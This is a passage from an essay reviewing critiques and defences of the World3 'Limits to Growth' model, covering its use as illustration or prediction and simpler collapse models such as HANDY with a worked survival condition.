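
Models can give specific answers, but they can also help people explore policies, find out which mechanisms matter, or question their assumptions. Lane (2019) argues in *New Truths Begin as Heresies* that the original world models served these broader purposes and did not forecast. He adds that a British government report praised them as a sound example of "illustrative modelling", but he co-wrote that report. Edmonds and Gershenson also regard World3 as an illustration of ideas, but they are more critical of the 1972 team. They argue that the team presented an exploratory model as if it could predict, and that critics then attacked it as a predictive one.

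Hayes, a harsher critic, agrees that growth has limits, but after rebuilding World3 himself he called it "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument". Climate models also simulate flows and feedback over decades, but they rest on well-understood physics, carefully checked measurements and the work of several hundred people. About a dozen people built World3 in a year or two, with no statistical analysis of its errors. Hayes was especially concerned about its use in policy. In the 1970s, Forrester recommended to a congressional committee that governments slow population growth by restricting investment in industry and food production. That policy could leave people hungry, so recommending it requires much stronger evidence than a plausible illustration.

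In *Limits to Simulated Growth*, the computer scientist Recht (2026) draws on the historian Kevin Baker to argue that simulations can be so persuasive because changing the settings and watching a new world unfold makes them feel real. Forrester, like the 1972 team, thought computer models were better than the ones in people's heads. Recht replies that people also form new mental models by using them. He warns that if small changes can have surprising effects, one bad modelling choice can too. However, it is premature to say before 2072, as he does, that the doom in *The Limits to Growth* did not happen.

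Some defenders now want to use World3 for more than illustration. In *Are we on the Edge of Collapse*, Bardi (2025) writes that although he always says models are not predictions, they can start to be seen as predictive tools as the future approaches. He compares this to forecasting the path of a tropical storm. But a model does not become more accurate as the date it forecasts gets closer. Storm forecasters rely on tested physics, constant measurements and a record of thousands of earlier storms. World3 has no comparable record, because it models a single world that has never been through the collapse in question.

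*Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (Wang and Zhi, 2025) proposes a much simpler model than World3, with three variables for the economy, the environment and society. Its equations are easier to analyse, but representing the whole environment with a single number makes the aggregation problem worse.

In September 2026, Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues (2026), in *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects*, reduced the question of collapse to four equations. They argue that nobody can set World3's "thousands of parameters" realistically, though Hayes counted only a little over 400 numbers. Their own model follows population, renewable resources, non-renewable resources and stored goods. If population does not affect nature's ability to regrow, people can survive in a steady state only if

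*B* < *h* < *B* + *C*

Here *h* is how fast each person can harvest renewable resources when they are plentiful, *B* is how much each person uses when population is steady, and *C* is nature's capacity to regrow. For example, if *B* is 0.5 and *C* is 1, *h* must be between 0.5 and 1.5. Below that range people cannot gather enough to live on, and above it they harvest resources faster than they can regrow.

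The size of the non-renewable stock does not appear in this condition, because the stock is always empty by the time a surviving population stabilizes. Its size can affect the path to that point, but long-term survival depends on renewable resources, which World3 does not represent as a separate sector. Badoual and colleagues also found that permanent damage to nature always leads to a population collapse in their model. If nature can recover, even after a delay, society may survive, and late action often prevents extinction.

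Simple models can mislead too, as Badoual and colleagues show with Easter Island. In a well-known two-variable model, the islanders use up their resources and their population collapses. The model matched the accepted history of the island, but later research found that this collapse never happened.
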